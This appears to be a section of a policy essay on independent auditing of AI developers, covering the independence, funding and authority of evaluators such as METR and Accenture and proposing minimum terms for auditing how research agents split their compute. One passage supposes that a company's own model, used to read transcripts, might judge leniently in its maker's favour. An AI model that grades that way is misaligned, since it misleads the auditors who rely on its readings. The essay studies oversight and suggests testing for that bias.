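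Goodfire, an interpretability company, is an example of how loosely people can use the word "assessor". Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but someone helping a team improve its training runs is badly placed to tell the public how the company divides its effort.

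### How independent the evaluators are

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Four days after Amodei published that comparison, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its own question with "No". Gyges's objections concern personal ties, money, staffing and authority, and they are not equally strong when applied to a task audit.

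METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Citing this, Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Later events gave this concern some support. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR sensibly disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, but the case still shows that a developer may want to hire the people who are checking it.

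METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that they provide tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that tokens are the developers' main product and can be worth millions of dollars.

Auditors who use AI to read long transcripts can't easily avoid using the audited company's own model. Sending the transcripts to another developer's model could expose them to a competitor, so the only other practical choice is a model with downloadable weights running on secure machines. Auditors who use the company's model could pay the normal price for the tokens instead of accepting free use as a gift, but they would still have to test, on tasks with known labels, whether the model is lenient towards the company.

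Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects that people understood all along that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. If that total includes the RAND money, the RAND share is about a seventh. That is enough to require disclosure, but probably not enough for METR to depend on it.

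Commercial evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has some interest in those clients trusting AI. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

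Gyges argues that METR, with about 35 employees, few of them working directly on evaluations, couldn't even record what a company of thousands is doing, let alone check it. This is a strong objection to METR as a general supervisor but a weak one to a task audit, because the number of tasks to sample doesn't depend on the size of the company. If two coders each spent two hours on each of 400 tasks, sorting them would take 1,600 hours. METR's assessment of research speed used roughly 1,100 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks. Six embedded evaluators could finish the sorting in about seven weeks, though they would need more time for interviews and for comparing the records with the chips.

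Gyges considers authority the least of these problems, but for a task audit it may be the greatest, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas banks can't opt out of supervision. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

#### The case for voluntary access

The paper by Brundage and colleagues, whose authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, contains a good argument for accepting access on imperfect terms, though not every author necessarily endorses every claim in it. Public information rarely shows how a company ran its tests or whether it softened a negative result, so evaluators who refuse non-public access can offer little assurance. Early arrangements can also become "soft law" that shapes what later regulators can realistically demand. Evaluators who wait for a regulator may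 therefore find that nobody has worked out how to conduct the audits.

METR's record provides some evidence that auditors can rely on voluntary access and still criticize a developer publicly. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but said the evidence in the company's February risk report was inadequate to show this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR then published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original to readers, so Anthropic couldn't remove the criticism from public view by correcting its report.

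These are real criticisms, and they don't fit well with Gyges's blunt "No". But a developer could tolerate them, since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk. It is harder to know what would happen if an evaluator said publicly that a company's central safety claim was false.

Auditors' personal ties and funding matter less for a task audit than for a judgement about catastrophic risk, because a second team can sort the same sample and show if the first team was lenient. The company's power to end the audit matters more, because if it cancels before anyone draws the sample, a second team has nothing to sort.

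#### What follows from a bad finding

The main penalty for a bad finding is currently publicity. After its criticism in the spring, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report, but such a revision depends on the company's cooperation. According to Chan and Huamani, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence did pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic notes, but that pledge is much weaker than a duty to act on what the auditors find.

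A low share of effort may not call for punishment. If a company says that alignment receives 6% of its agents' compute and an auditor finds 5.5%, the company has been honest, whatever people think of its priorities. A bad finding is a large gap between what the company said and what the auditors measured, or a refusal that prevents them from measuring it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits need both meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. The simplest standard for an effort share is that the published claim must be true.

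### Minimum terms for an effort-share audit

None of the agreements described above is for an audit of how research agents divide their effort. The minimum terms below are inferred from those agreements and from the statistical requirements of such an audit. No developer or evaluator has proposed them in this form.

1. The auditors may read every sampled record in full, including its parent tasks. They may also see the metered compute totals and the later use of a task's output, and may interview the people who requested the work. Employee-like access, such as METR has at Anthropic, might cover most of this.

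2. The company closes and fingerprints the full list before the auditors draw a random sample from it. It can't replace a record that it would rather not show. If it withholds any, the auditors report how many and widen the published range to allow for them. METR's freedom to sample at OpenAI is a partial precedent.

3. Both sides publish the question, the period, the unit of effort and the number of draws before the work starts. The company may pause the audit for a security emergency. If it narrows or ends the work, the auditors may immediately publish that fact, the company's reason and any result they have so far. This would have told the public why Anthropic dropped the compute check.

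4. The company may redact the details of its research and may correct factual errors within a fixed period, such as 30 days. It may not redact the effort share, the margin of error, the coders' error rates, the size of the "both" category, the gap in the records or the auditors' reasons for doubt. Apollo's protection against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is a good start, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular number will survive.

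5. The parties fix the fee in advance, and it doesn't depend on the result. A pooled fund would be better than direct payment. The auditors disclose donations, free tokens and job offers, hold no shares in the company, and observe a cooling-off period before joining it.

6. If the audit contradicts a public claim, the company corrects the claim wherever it made it, within a period set in advance. Its board receives the full report, and so does a regulator if one has the power to receive it in confidence. Without a regulator, the contract should at least let the auditors announce that the company has missed the deadline.

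Some of these terms are more negotiable than others. A company could pay the auditors directly if another team, paid by someone else, re-sorted part of the sample. It could also keep the most sensitive records on its premises. But later checks cannot make up for letting the company choose the sample or barring the auditors from publishing the effort share.
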